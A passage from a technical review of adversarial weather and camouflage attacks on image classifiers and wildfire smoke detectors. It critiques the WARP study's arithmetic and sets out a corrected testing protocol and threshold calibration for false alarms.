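| *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, 2024 | Whole image, cloud | Changed label | UCM and NWPU aerial and satellite pictures; eight networks | 90.7% on UCM, 94.7% on NWPU | 34–48% on UCM, 43–70% on NWPU |
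| Zhuang and colleagues, 2026 | Whole image, fog | Changed label | UCM and NWPU; eight networks | 96.8% on UCM, nearly 100% on NWPU | 51.6% on UCM, 83.7% on NWPU |

UCM and NWPU are collections of pictures taken from above and sorted into scene types such as forest, river and golf course. NWPU originally had a "cloud" category too, but the 2024 and 2026 experiments left it out to avoid confusion with the artificial weather. This was reasonable, but it meant that a classifier shown a heavily fogged picture could not give the sensible answer "cloud" and had to name some kind of place.

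The methods differ in what they tune and in how they keep the result natural. Gao and colleagues tuned the brightness of the haze and the density of the air from place to place. They smoothed both, kept them close to ordinary starting values and kept the haze colourless. They also estimated the distance to each part of the scene so that haze would thicken with distance. The cloud method of 2024 tunes a short list of numbers that control the cloud's shape and thickness. A generator trained on ordinary random clouds turns these numbers into an image. Zhuang and colleagues tuned the fog map directly, but smoothed it repeatedly and fixed its overall strength.

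Du and colleagues optimised their patches to fool the detector, rather than to look like cloud to a person. They measured 80 exterior paints and tuned the mixture at each pixel, so that every colour in the patch could be mixed from real paint. In some versions they also made the patch resemble hills or desert in visible light. Since the detector uses near-infrared light as well as blue, a patch can look like desert to a person and still push the detector towards "cloud". Each restriction made the patch less effective. Without the restriction to real paints, the patch caused false reports in 97 percent of the test scenes, while the version with the most restrictions did so in 63 percent. At the satellite's resolution, the patch would be a square two kilometres on each side.

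These figures should be compared with a baseline, because even untuned fog can make a picture hard to classify if it is thick enough. Zhuang and colleagues tested untuned fog at the same strength as their tuned fog, contributing 60 percent of the value of every pixel, and most of the networks kept more than 90 percent of their usual accuracy. Most of the tuned fog's success therefore came from the tuning. The uniform haze of Gao and colleagues, which rarely changed a label, is a less useful baseline because they tuned it too, though with only two values to adjust.

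Careful tuning may have contributed less in the 2024 experiment. The search started with 100 random clouds for every picture, and successful attacks needed to try an average of only 207 clouded versions of a picture on UCM and 149 on NWPU. Many pictures were probably misclassified with one of the first hundred or so clouds, before the search had refined them much. If so, the result shows how easily a worst case turns up when somebody tries many clouds and counts the one that works, as with the 200 positions in the earlier example.

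Du and colleagues compared their patched scenes only with the same scenes without a patch, which they had chosen because the detector labelled them clear. The increase in false reports is far too large to be chance, but the comparison can't show how much of it a plain white square of the same size would have caused.

Transfer matters because an attacker often has no access to the model under attack. In a transfer test, researchers tune a pattern on one or more models and then try it on another. Zhuang and colleagues tuned their fog on three networks together and tried it on five others, where it did better on average than the seven noise attacks they tested. They did not test the 2024 cloud method, and its figures are hard to compare with theirs because the 2024 clouds were tuned on one network at a time. Against AlexNet, an old network, the best of these single-source clouds succeeded in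 83 percent of cases on NWPU and the newer fog in 75 percent, though each team had trained its own copy of AlexNet.

All the transfer tests also used fairly similar networks for tuning and as targets. The networks are all convolutional, several are about a decade old, and in the UCM and NWPU tests the target networks were trained on the same images as those used for tuning. A commercial smoke detector has different training data and a different task, so fog that transfers between these classifiers may not affect it.

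In one version of the fog attack, Zhuang and colleagues chose the wrong label in advance, which is the closest these whole-image experiments come to a false alarm. The classifiers gave that label 97.7 percent of the time on UCM and 99.9 percent on NWPU. If one of the labels had been "smoke", the attack could have produced false alarms at will. But the attacker would need the model's internals and control of the image file, and anyone who controlled the file could paste in a picture of smoke instead, so ordinary clouds are the more pressing problem for most camera operators.

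### Patches that look natural

Researchers have also disguised patches as things other than weather. *CamoPatch* (Williams and Li, 2023) builds patches from semi-transparent coloured circles. A program adjusts the position, size, colour and transparency of the circles and moves the patch around the picture. Among the patches that cause an error, it keeps the one most similar to the part of the picture it covers. One such patch made a classifier label a tree frog as a grasshopper. Williams and Li report that their patches worked at least as well as earlier ones while changing the picture less.

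Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, made their patches with an image generator trained on everyday photographs. The generator produces a picture from a list of 128 numbers, so the search adjusted those numbers instead of nearly 200,000 pixel values. The patches still often looked highly abstract. The researchers therefore limited how extreme the 128 numbers could become and rewarded patches that a classifier could recognise as a particular kind of object. They note that a tighter limit makes the patches look more natural but weakens the attack. The patches hide people from detectors, so they cause misses, not false alarms.

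"Natural" means different things in these experiments, and the measures of it can contradict each other. Williams and Li measure the distance between the patch and the pixels it replaces. This suits a patch meant to disappear, but a white cloud in front of a dark hill scores badly, however realistic it is. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* makes this objection to distance measures. Its clouds change the pixels more than competing attacks do but look more natural to its authors, which is plausible, though they are judging their own work.

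Gao and colleagues measured image quality with NIQE, an automatic score in which lower is better. Their tuned haze scored about 5.7 on ImageNet, while one of the noise attacks scored about 5.0, even though it left noise patterns that people can easily see. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the score is imperfect, and this example suggests that it is a poor way to decide whether a cloud belongs in a scene.

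Human ratings are the obvious alternative. Lapid and colleagues used surveys to assess the naturalness of their patches, and a tester could do something similar with clouds. Ideally, the tester would show raters a mix of frames with pasted clouds and frames with real ones, in random order, and ask whether anything had been added to each picture. The real clouds are needed as a baseline because people who expect trickery will suspect them too. If raters thought that 30 percent of the real clouds and 34 percent of the cut-outs were pasted in (both figures are invented), the cut-outs would be nearly as convincing as real clouds, even though raters suspected a third of them.

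For smoke, testers also need to ask what the object is, because a patch that looks like smoke can look perfectly natural. If experienced camera analysts call a cut-out smoke from a single frame, the model has made a mistake that people make too. Testers should record whether each cloud looks natural and what it appears to be, preferably before they know how the model reacted to it.

### Controls

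An alarm after pasting doesn't prove that the model mistook a cloud for smoke. The software may have changed the picture when saving it, the patch may have left a visible join, or the model may react to any pale shape. Four controls help separate these explanations, and the tester should run each on the same frames as the cloud test.

The simplest control is the original image, opened and saved with the same software and settings as the patched frames but with nothing pasted in. This control is useful because compression can change a model's answer. When Zhuang and colleagues compressed their fogged pictures as low-quality JPEGs, the share of labels that the fog changed on one network fell from 96.6 to 30.1 percent. Tuned patterns are probably more fragile than ordinary pictures, but if an ordinary frame scores just below the alarm threshold, a small change can be enough to raise it above.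 Saving in a lossless format avoids most of the problem.

A patch of local background tests whether pasting itself causes false alarms. The tester copies part of the same frame, such as forest from nearby on the same slope, and pastes it with the cloud's outline and soft edges. The patch contains nothing from outside the frame, so any extra alarms probably come from the join or from the disturbed pattern of the scene.

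A neutral patch has the same size and edges as the cloud but not its appearance. This is the hardest control to design for smoke, because the obvious choice, a plain pale patch with soft edges, looks like haze. If it sets off as many alarms as the cloud, the tester can't tell whether the model reacts to pasted objects in general or to anything that looks like haze. A piece of rock or foliage, brightened to match the cloud's average brightness, is safer. The plain pale patch is still worth including as an extra condition, because comparing it with the cloud shows whether the cloud's texture matters. Using several neutral patches makes the result depend less on any one that happens to resemble something the model has learned.

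The last control is a cut-out of real smoke, the model's intended target, with the same size, opacity and edge treatment as the cloud. It shows whether the test can set off an alarm at all. If pasted smoke doesn't raise an alarm, the lack of alarms for pasted clouds proves nothing. The smoke should come from pictures outside the model's training data, since the model might recognise smoke it was trained on unusually well.

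The following invented results show how the controls work together. Each figure is the number of alarms in 1,000 placements on smoke-free frames.

| Condition (invented figures) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, saved again | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Local background pasted in | 6 | 118 | 5 |
| Neutral patch | 11 | 131 | 6 |
| Cloud cut-out | 140 | 142 | 7 |
| Real smoke cut-out | 620 | 310 | 9 |

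The controls do not support the conclusions that the cloud cut-outs alone would suggest, which are that models A and B are equally prone to mistake clouds for smoke and that model C is excellent. Model A raises many alarms for clouds and few for background or neutral patches, so it does react to the cloud's appearance. Model B raises nearly as many alarms for a pasted piece of the same hillside as for a cloud, so it is mostly reacting to the pasting itself. Pasting will not occur in real footage, and the tester should improve the blending before drawing any conclusion about clouds.

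The small remaining difference for model B, 142 alarms against 131, deserves a closer look, and the best way is to compare the two patches at each placement. Say that at 102 placements both the cloud and the neutral patch set off an alarm, at 40 only the cloud did, and at 29 only the neutral patch did. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses just the placements where the two disagree:

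(40 − 29)² / (40 + 29) = 1.8.

The test statistic is below the conventional threshold of 3.84, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The test also assumes that the placements are independent, but many share a cloud or a frame, so the evidence is probably even weaker than the statistic suggests.

Model C looks excellent on the clouds, but it also missed nearly all of the pasted smoke. The smoke patches may have been too small or too faint for it, or it may be bad at detecting smoke. To find out, the tester should enlarge the smoke cut-outs or make them more opaque until they regularly set off alarms, then repeat the tests with the clouds and the other controls at the same settings.

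## Pasting a cloud at every position and counting the changes

Ide and Yang's Wildfire Adversarial Robustness Procedure (WARP), which appeared in the journal *Fire* in January 2025, is the closest published match to the cut-out tests described above. They give enough numbers to check their arithmetic. Their counts of boxes drawn on the pasted cloud are consistent but hard to interpret. Their much larger figures for pictures that changed from "no smoke" to "smoke" do not fit the formula they give. The evidence from WARP is a single experiment, and there seems to be no published replication or later paper that uses the procedure.

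### How the test works

Ide and Yang took 1,661 frames, all containing smoke, from the cameras of HPWREN, a research network run from San Diego. They divided each frame into a 25 × 25 grid of slots, pasted their cumulus cloud into the centre of one slot, ran the detector, and repeated this for each of the 625 slots. This gave 1,038,125 placements for each detector.

The experiment used two detectors. YOLOv8n is a small convolutional network, which builds its answer from neighbouring pixels, and has 3.2 million adjustable parameters. RT-DETR-l is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly, and has 33 million. Before any cloud was pasted in, YOLOv8n drew at least one box in 1,496 of the 1,661 frames and RT-DETR-l in 1,102. The remaining 165 and 559 frames, respectively, count as misses.

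Ide and Yang made the cloud 25 by 25 pixels but do not specify whether they pasted it before or after shrinking the frames, so its size when it reached the detectors is unclear. In a picture 640 pixels wide, which they give as the typical input for a detector, each slot is 25.6 pixels wide and the cloud nearly fills it. If they pasted it into a frame 3,072 pixels wide, it would have been only about 5 pixels across after shrinking. Anyone repeating the test should settle this first. The calculations below assume the 640-pixel picture wherever the cloud's size matters.

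### What α, β and γ count

For α and β, Ide and Yang reduce the detector's output to one answer per picture, and a box anywhere in the picture counts as "smoke". For γ, they check whether a box sits on the cloud. For frame i,

α_i = (positions where the answer changes from "smoke" to "no smoke") / 625,

β_i = (positions where the answer changes from "no smoke" to "smoke") / 625,

γ_i = (positions where a box matches the cloud with an IoU of at least 0.5) / 625.

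They then average each measure over all 1,661 frames.

Suppose a detector finds the plume in one frame but draws no box when the cloud is at five of the 625 positions, so α for that frame is 5/625 = 0.008. In another frame, the detector misses the plume but draws a box somewhere when the cloud is at 50 positions, so β is 0.08. If a box lands on the cloud at two positions, γ is 0.0032.

β is the measure most easily misread. Because every frame contains smoke, a change from "no smoke" to "smoke" turns a miss into a true positive, which sounds like an improvement. If the new box is on the cloud, the detector has still not found the plume and has made a second mistake. If the new box is on the plume, the cloud has somehow helped. β counts both cases alike.

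### The noise test

WARP also includes a test without any pasted cloud. Ide and Yang added random grain to the whole picture, replacing each pixel value x with

x′ = (1 − a)x + aσr,

where a is the noise level, σ is the standard deviation of the picture's pixel values and r is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They raised a from 0 to 0.4 in 400 steps and measured the loss of mAP (mean average precision), a standard score that rewards a detector for finding its target, avoiding wrong boxes and fitting its boxes tightly.

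The gap between the detectors was widest at a = 0.21, where RT-DETR-l lost 86.5 percent of its mAP and YOLOv8n lost 50.8 percent. At this level, both detectors labeled cloud as smoke in one of the examples shown, and RT-DETR-l reported smoke in another that contained no cloud.

The factor (1 − a) also darkens the picture, by 21 percent at that noise level. Ide and Yang note that the noise is barely visible and looks like dimming. Some of the loss may therefore come from the darkening rather than the grain. Running the detectors on darkened frames without grain would have separated the two effects.

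### The results

| | YOLOv8n | RT-DETR-l |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a box before pasting | 1,496 | 1,102 |
| Frames without one | 165 | 559 |
| Average α | 8.67 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Average β | 0.495 | 0.337 |
| Average γ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.44 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Frames with γ above zero | 32 | 91 |
| Placements with a box on the cloud (arithmetic) | 32 | 98 |
| Share of these in the middle fifth of the picture | 81.25% | 88% |

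γ is the most direct measure of whether the detectors took the cloud for smoke, and it is easier to grasp as a count. In each of the 32 frames that fooled YOLOv8n, a box matched the cloud at exactly one position, which makes 32 placements. RT-DETR-l drew a matching box at one position in 85 frames, at two positions in five frames and at three positions in one frame, for a total of 98. These counts come to one placement in about 32,400 for YOLOv8n and one in about 10,600 for RT-DETR-l.

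The same results look far worse when counted by frame. At least one position fooled YOLOv8n in 1.9 percent of the frames and RT-DETR-l in 5.5 percent. With 625 positions per frame, the rate by frame is about 600 times the rate by position.

α is tiny. Ide and Yang do not give the number of changes behind it, but 9/1,038,125 is 8.67 × 10⁻⁶, so YOLOv8n lost its detection at nine placements. All nine could come from one frame, so the difference between nine and zero is poor evidence that RT-DETR-l is sturdier. Nor does a low α mean that clouds seldom hide smoke. A cloud this small covers a large plume only in part, and if the detector loses the plume but has a stray box elsewhere, the frame still counts as found.

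Ide and Yang suggest that self-attention, which lets a transformer relate distant parts of a picture, helped RT-DETR-l with α and β but hurt it with γ. This is possible, but they trained one model of each type, and RT-DETR-l has ten times as many parameters as YOLOv8n, so the differences could also be due to size or a lucky training run. They also recommend further studies before drawing a firm conclusion.

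Only five frames fooled both detectors. Chance alone would produce about two if the two sets of fooled frames were unrelated (32 × 91/1,661 = 1.75), but four of the five came from a single camera, at SMER TCS9. Ide and Yang also show two frames in which RT-DETR-l went wrong at several positions, and both came from Otay Mountain on the same day in August 2019. Frames from one camera share a skyline, a lens and often a fire, so the 91 fooled frames provide much less evidence than 91 independent observations would.

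### The horizon effect

The wrong boxes are concentrated in a horizontal strip across the middle of the picture. Ide and Yang added up the deceptions at each grid position and found 81.25 percent of YOLOv8n's and 88 percent of RT-DETR-l's in this strip, which covers a fifth of the picture. Those percentages work out to 26 of YOLOv8n's 32 deceptions and about 86 of RT-DETR-l's 98, where an even spread would put about 6 and 20. This is a strong bias, though Ide and Yang call it slight. Row for row, deceptions were about 17 times as frequent inside the strip as outside it for YOLOv8n, and about 29 times for RT-DETR-l.

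Ide and Yang suggest that the detectors may over-focus on the horizon, which usually runs through this strip. But the strip also contains most of the smoke in these frames, and they found that the detectors went wrong when the cloud was close to the smoke. The cause could therefore be the smoke rather than the horizon.

Some deceptions may not be mistakes. Suppose the detector has drawn a correct 25 by 25 pixel box around a young plume, and a cloud of the same size is pasted over it, offset 8 pixels to one side. The box and the cloud share 17 × 25 = 425 of their combined 825 pixels, for an IoU of 0.52. WARP counts this as a deception even if the box has not moved and still marks the visible part of the plume.

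This could happen often enough to affect the results. If plumes lie at random relative to the grid, a correct box of exactly this size would match the cloud in one of the slots in about 24 percent of frames (rough arithmetic, for clouds spaced 25.6 pixels apart). About 130 such plumes among the 1,661 frames could produce all 32 of YOLOv8n's deceptions. Ide and Yang do not report how many plumes were this size. They set aside cases in which the cloud completely covered the smoke as rare, because this can happen at only one or two positions per frame. But the deceptions also occurred at only one or two positions in every frame that fooled YOLOv8n and in 90 of the 91 that fooled RT-DETR-l.

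γ can also undercount. A box of 36 by 36 pixels centred on the cloud contains all of it, but the IoU is only 625/1,296 = 0.48, so WARP ignores it. It also ignores most cases in which a detector takes the cloud and the plume for one larger plume and draws a single big box around both.

Smoke-free frames would remove the overlap problem, since they contain no plume for a correct box to mark. If the sensitive strip still appeared, a tester could crop the frames so that the ridge line sits higher or lower. If the strip moved with the ridge, that would suggest that the detector responds to the setting. If it stayed in the middle, the detector probably responds to the position in the picture.

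### β exceeds its own ceiling

Ide and Yang report a β of 0.495 for YOLOv8n, but the formula can't give more than 0.099 for this detector. Only a frame that the detector missed at first can change from "no smoke" to "smoke". YOLOv8n missed 165 of the 1,661 frames, so the other 1,496 contribute zeros to the average. Even if every placement in every missed frame produced a box, the average over all frames would be 165/1,661 = 0.099.

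For RT-DETR-l the ceiling is 559/1,661 = 0.337, the share of frames it missed before any cloud was pasted. The reported β is also 0.337. Taken literally, that value means the cloud made RT-DETR-l draw a box at practically every position in every frame it had missed.

β may have been averaged over the missed frames only. That would make both values possible, but α doesn't follow the same rule. Nine changes over all 1,038,125 placements give the published α exactly, but no whole number of changes gives it over the 935,000 placements in frames where YOLOv8n had found smoke. The α and β columns may also have been swapped. The table below gives the number of changes under each reading.

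| Reading of the published β | YOLOv8n (0.495) | RT-DETR-l (0.337) | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all frames | Impossible | Changes at practically all 349,375 placements in missed frames | YOLOv8n's value is five times the ceiling |
| Average over missed frames only | About 51,000 changes in 103,125 placements | About 117,700 in 349,375 | Departs from the formula, and from the way α fits |
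| α and β swapped, average over all frames | Smoke lost at about 513,900 of 935,000 placements | Smoke lost at about 349,800 of 688,750 | Conflicts with a statement that RT-DETR-l never lost smoke it had found |

Ide and Yang's description partly supports a swap. They write that a cloud easily overturns a report of smoke, while reports of no smoke are robust, which is the reverse of what their formulas and table imply. But in the same passage they note that RT-DETR-l never changed from smoke to no smoke, which agrees with the table as printed. A swap would also imply, oddly, that a cloud about the size of one slot makes YOLOv8n miss the plume at more than half of all positions, most of them nowhere near the plume.

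Averaging over missed frames looks like the most natural repair, but the result is still puzzling. At most 32 of YOLOv8n's roughly 51,000 changes to "smoke" can have involved a box that matched the cloud. Some of the rest may have involved boxes that enclosed the cloud loosely, but these seem unlikely to have outnumbered matching ones by more than a thousand to one. Random disturbance from the pasting is not a good explanation either, because it should lower scores as well as raise them, and YOLOv8n lost its detection at only nine placements.

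A difference between the two runs would explain the pattern better. If the pasted frames went through the detector with a lower confidence threshold, or at a different size, many missed frames would change to "smoke" wherever the cloud was pasted, and few found frames would change back. This is a guess, but a tester could easily check it by running the 165 and 559 missed frames again through the software used for pasting, without adding a cloud. If boxes appear in about half of the 165 and a third of the 559, the cloud did not cause the changes.

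Ide and Yang state in a later version of the paper that the code is open source. Its averaging step should show which reading is right. Until someone checks it, citing β as the probability that a cloud causes a false alarm is premature.

### Smoke in every frame

Even a correct β would not be a false alarm rate, because WARP's test set has no smoke-free pictures. The frames that a detector missed are a poor substitute because they contain smoke, perhaps too faint to reach the threshold. A slight disturbance could push such a frame above the threshold even if it would not affect the result for an empty hillside.

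A test on smoky frames alone can also give a useless detector a good score. A detector that reported smoke in every picture would have an α of 0, because it would never lose smoke it had found, and a β of 0, because it would have no missed frames to change. Qi and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with Idefics2, an open-source AI model that seemed better than its open-source rivals on smoky images because its random answers were sometimes right. They tested smoke-free images separately.

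WARP also lacks a neutral patch and the other controls described in the previous section, so the cloud's edges or brightness alone may have caused some of the boxes. This affects what γ means more than how large it is, because the total of 32 or 98 placements already includes the effects of all such causes. For this cloud at this size, the effect of its cloud-like appearance on γ is probably no larger than the published figures, unless many loose boxes went uncounted.

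### "Struggled" or "relatively rare"

Ide and Yang write in the abstract that both models "generally struggled" to tell the pasted clouds from real smoke, but in the results they describe local deception as "relatively rare" in both. The abstract alone gives the opposite impression from the counts. The later version leaves out the remark about rarity but has the same counts.

The remark about rarity is better supported, because it describes γ, which records whether the detector put a box on the cloud, and the counts behind γ add up. The stronger claim seems to depend on β, which has an arithmetical problem and does not record where the box was. WARP therefore supports the modest conclusion that both detectors very seldom put a closely fitting box on one small cumulus picture, and that most of the exceptions were in the middle of the image and near smoke.

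Clouds may still cause errors. The satellite classifier that Chodavarapu tested did badly on cloudy pictures, but the cloud affected far more of the picture than WARP's did. A low bank of fog along a ridge is also much larger than WARP's cloud, and the experiment does not show how the same two detectors would respond to it.

### A corrected protocol

Most of WARP's weaknesses are easy to fix, and the corrected test can be much smaller than the original. The grid search used over a million runs per detector on one cloud. A tester learns more from fewer runs spread across more cameras, more clouds and a set of controls.

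| | WARP | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 1,661, all with smoke | Smoke-free frames for false alarms, and a separate set of smoky frames for misses |
| Clouds | One, at one size | Several dozen, at several sizes |
| Comparison | The original frame | The frame saved again, local background, a neutral patch and real smoke |
| What counts | Any box for α and β, a closely fitting box for γ | A new alarm, with the position of its box recorded |
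| Uncertainty | None given | Intervals computed by camera |

A reasonable size for a first test is 400 smoke-free frames, ten from each of 40 cameras. Someone should check the minutes after each frame, or the local fire records, to make sure that a pale spot on the horizon is not an unlabelled fire. The tester then picks 20 positions in each frame, for 8,000 placements, and uses each of 40 clouds 200 times across different cameras. The tester repeats every placement with local background, a neutral patch and real smoke, and also runs each frame once with nothing pasted in. The total is 32,400 runs for one patch size, about 3 percent of WARP's total per detector.

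The positions need not cover the picture evenly. Since WARP found most deceptions in the middle fifth, the tester can put ten of the 20 positions in that strip and ten elsewhere, as long as the final figure gives each area its true weight. If clouds set off alarms at 3 percent of the positions in the strip and 0.5 percent elsewhere (invented figures), the rate for the whole picture is

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.0%.

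A plain average of the two rates would give 1.75 percent and exaggerate the problem.

The main measure should be the new-alarm rate. The tester fixes the confidence threshold t in advance, then re-saves each frame with nothing pasted in and runs the classifier on it. Frames whose highest score already reaches t are ordinary false alarms, which the tester should report separately. In the remaining frames, a new alarm is a placement that raises the highest score to t or above. Subtracting the neutral patch's new-alarm rate from the cloud's, at the same placements, gives the part due to the cloud's appearance.

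The position of the new box is still worth recording, but IoU is the wrong measure for it. A better measure is the share of the cloud inside the box, with a minimum of, say, one half, so that both loose and tight boxes around the cloud count. The tester should also record the highest score with and without the cloud at every placement, because a detector whose score rises from 0.05 to 0.45 whenever a cloud appears produces no new alarms at a threshold of 0.5 but would produce many at 0.4.

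A separate test should use smoky frames to measure whether clouds make the detector miss real plumes. In that test, a plume should count as found only if a box overlaps the region that annotators marked as smoke. In WARP, a stray box elsewhere in the frame, such as on a rock face, is enough to count as a detection.

Confidence intervals should treat the camera as the unit, because one awkward view can produce most of the alarms. In an invented test with 20 cameras and 500 placements on each, clouds set off 81 new alarms on one camera and one on each of the other 19, a rate of 100 in 10,000, or 1.0 percent. Treating every placement as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

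A bootstrap by camera gives a more realistic range. The computer draws 20 cameras at random from the 20, allowing repeats, keeps all the placements from each camera it draws, and calculates the rate again. If it draws the awkward camera K times, the rate is (20 + 80K)/10,000. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results run from 0.2 percent, where the awkward camera is absent, to 2.6 percent, where it appears three times. The test shows that one camera has a serious problem but provides rather little information about the average camera.

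*AI4Fire* applies the same idea to fires. Its 224 frames come from 28 camera sequences but only 17 fires, so it uses the fire as the unit when computing intervals. It widens the intervals by a further 11.5 percent because 17 groups are few, and still does not claim that they have exactly the stated coverage. Smoke-free frames have no fire to group by, so the camera is the natural unit. If several cameras share a mountaintop and record the same weather, grouping by site is safer.

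A test of this size cannot measure very rare events. If none of the 8,000 cloud placements set off an alarm, the usual rule of thumb gives an upper limit on the alarm rate of 3/8,000, or about 0.04 percent. Clustering by camera and cloud would raise that limit. WARP's γ was well below 0.04 percent. A tester who wants to measure rates that low needs to add cameras and clouds before adding positions per frame.

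Finally, the tester should publish one row for each placement, listing the camera, frame, cloud, position, patch type, and scores before and after. Readers could then quickly recompute WARP's β.

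## Measuring false alarms on ordinary images and setting the threshold

A paste test can't show how many false alarms a camera will raise, because that also depends on how often clouds like the pasted ones appear in its view. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on 5 percent of frames with a low cloud on a ridge. If such clouds appear in 1 percent of a desert camera's frames, they cause false alarms in 0.05 percent of its frames. If they appear in 30 percent of a coastal camera's frames, they cause false alarms in 1.5 percent.

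Ordinary footage contains steam, dust and lamps that nobody thought to paste in, so the tester also has to run the model on unaltered, smoke-free pictures and count the false alarms. WARP could not do this because all its frames contained smoke.

### What box scores leave out

Papers on detectors usually report mean average precision (mAP), which cannot replace this count. Say a detector draws 120 boxes at some threshold, 90 of them on real plumes, and the test set includes 1,000 smoke-free pictures. The detector's precision, the share of boxes that are right, is 75 percent wherever the 30 wrong boxes fall, but its false alarm rate depends on where they fall. The rate is 3 percent if they fall in 30 different smoke-free pictures, 0.3 percent if they all fall in three foggy ones, and zero if they all fall in smoky pictures.

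mAP averages precision over the detector's whole range of thresholds, so it has the same blind spot and doesn't describe any one setting of the alarm. Smoke-free pictures in which the detector draws no box don't enter into it at all. Adding a thousand pictures of clear blue sky would lower the false alarm rate and leave mAP where it was.

Box scores also drop for errors that don't matter to an alarm system, such as a badly placed box or a missed second box in the same picture. The two detectors that Sandireddy tested had unremarkable mAP scores of 0.746 and 0.771 at an IoU of 0.5. Yet when he gave each picture the score of its most confident box, a random picture with fire or smoke outscored a random picture without either about 99 percent of the time. That figure, known as the AUC, doesn't measure how well a detector performs at a particular threshold.

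### One threshold, two detectors

D-Fire, the collection Sandireddy used, has 21,527 pictures in four categories: fire only, smoke only, both, and neither. Pictures with neither often show scenes a model could mistake for fire or smoke. He ran two public detectors trained on D-Fire, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on its 4,306 test pictures. He saved every box with a confidence of at least 0.001 so he could try any higher threshold later without rerunning the detectors.

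He compared three rules for turning the boxes into one score per picture. The maximum rule takes the most confident box. The noisy-OR rule combines the three most confident boxes as

s = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃),

so that several weak boxes can add up. Boxes of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 score 0.4 under the maximum rule and 0.66 under noisy-OR. The area rule takes the maximum but ignores boxes that cover less than 0.1 percent of the picture. In a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, that is a square of about 20 by 20, so this rule would ignore the 14-pixel plume described earlier.

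| Detector and rule | Miss rate at t = 0.5 | False alarm rate at t = 0.5 | False alarm rate at a 5% miss target | False alarm rate at a 1% miss target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, maximum | 17.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv8n, noisy-OR | 7.6% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv8n, area | 18.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| YOLOv5s, maximum | 8.4% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| YOLOv5s, noisy-OR | 4.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
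| YOLOv5s, area | 9.9% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

A false alarm rate is hard to interpret without the miss rate at the same threshold. With the maximum rule and a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n had a slightly lower false alarm rate than YOLOv5s, at 0.7 against 0.9 percent, but it missed 17.3 percent of the pictures with fire or smoke, while YOLOv5s missed 8.4 percent. With thresholds of about 0.28 for YOLOv8n and 0.42 for YOLOv5s, both missed about 5 percent, and YOLOv5s had a clearly lower false alarm rate, at 1.4 against 2.3 percent.

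As the last column shows, lowering the miss target from 5 percent to 1 percent raised false alarms from 1.2–3.0 percent to 6.7–21.9 percent. Some of the hardest pictures contain only a thin plume or a tiny distant fire, and the threshold has to fall almost to zero to catch them. The area rule did worst because it discards small boxes, which are the only evidence in such pictures.

These rates include false alarms from all causes, not just clouds. Besides the foggy forest and the mountain clouds mentioned earlier, YOLOv8n's highest-scoring false alarms included a warm wall lamp in a bedroom, and street lights also triggered false alarms in YOLOv5s. Sandireddy did not count how many false alarms each cause produced.

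### Choosing the threshold from smoky pictures

Sandireddy set the thresholds in the last two columns with a conformal method, a way of using held-out examples to limit how often a model errs. It needs only pictures that contain the target:

1. Collect n such pictures that played no part in training, and compute one score for each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a miss target α, such as 0.05, and compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. (This α has nothing to do with the α in WARP.)
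4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm for every picture that reaches it.

For n = 1,150 and α = 0.05, α(n + 1) is 57.55, so k is 57 and the threshold is the 57th lowest score. If a new smoky picture is the same kind of picture as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,151 places when all the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The system misses the picture only if its score is among the lowest 57, so the chance of a miss is at most 57/1,151, or 4.95 percent.

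*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes a more general version for models that mark individual pixels. Each picture i has a loss Lᵢ between 0 and B, such as the share of the target's pixels that the model left out, and the threshold has to satisfy

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If a missed picture counts as 1 and any other as 0, this becomes (misses + 1)/1,151 ≤ 0.05. That allows at most 56 misses among the 1,150 pictures and gives the same threshold.

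The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of pictures, but a tester has only one set. With 1,150 independent pictures, the true miss rate would fall between about 4.3 and 5.6 percent roughly two times in three. A tester who wants to be 95 percent sure of staying under 5 percent needs a lower threshold, at roughly the 45th lowest score instead of the 57th. With fewer than 19 pictures and a 5 percent target, or fewer than 99 and a 1 percent target, k is zero and the method can meet the target only by raising an alarm for every picture.

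Frames from the same fire aren't independent. If the 1,150 frames came from only 15 fires, the tester would have closer to 15 independent cases, which is too few for a 5 percent target.

A bigger practical problem is deciding what counts as "the same kind of picture". Sandireddy randomly split the D-Fire test set in half 200 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring the errors on the other. The average miss rates all met their targets, as expected when both halves come from the same collection. He noticed two of the missed pictures were near-duplicates. Such pairs can end up in different halves, which makes the halves more alike than two separate collections would be. A harder test would set the threshold on pictures from some cameras and measure the misses on pictures from others.

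The target also applies to all positive pictures combined. At the 5 percent target with the maximum rule, the detectors missed 8.2 and 8.6 percent of the pictures that showed only smoke, but met the target overall because they missed a smaller share of the pictures with flames. Anyone setting up a wildfire camera should therefore choose the threshold using pictures of young plumes without flames. This will probably lower the threshold and produce more false alarms than the table shows.

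### What 1.2 percent means for 1,000 cameras

A network of 1,000 cameras that each take one frame a minute produces 1.44 million frames a day. At a false alarm rate of only 1.2 percent, 17,280 of those frames would be false alarms.

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common smoke is. If π is the share of frames with smoke, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

true share = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

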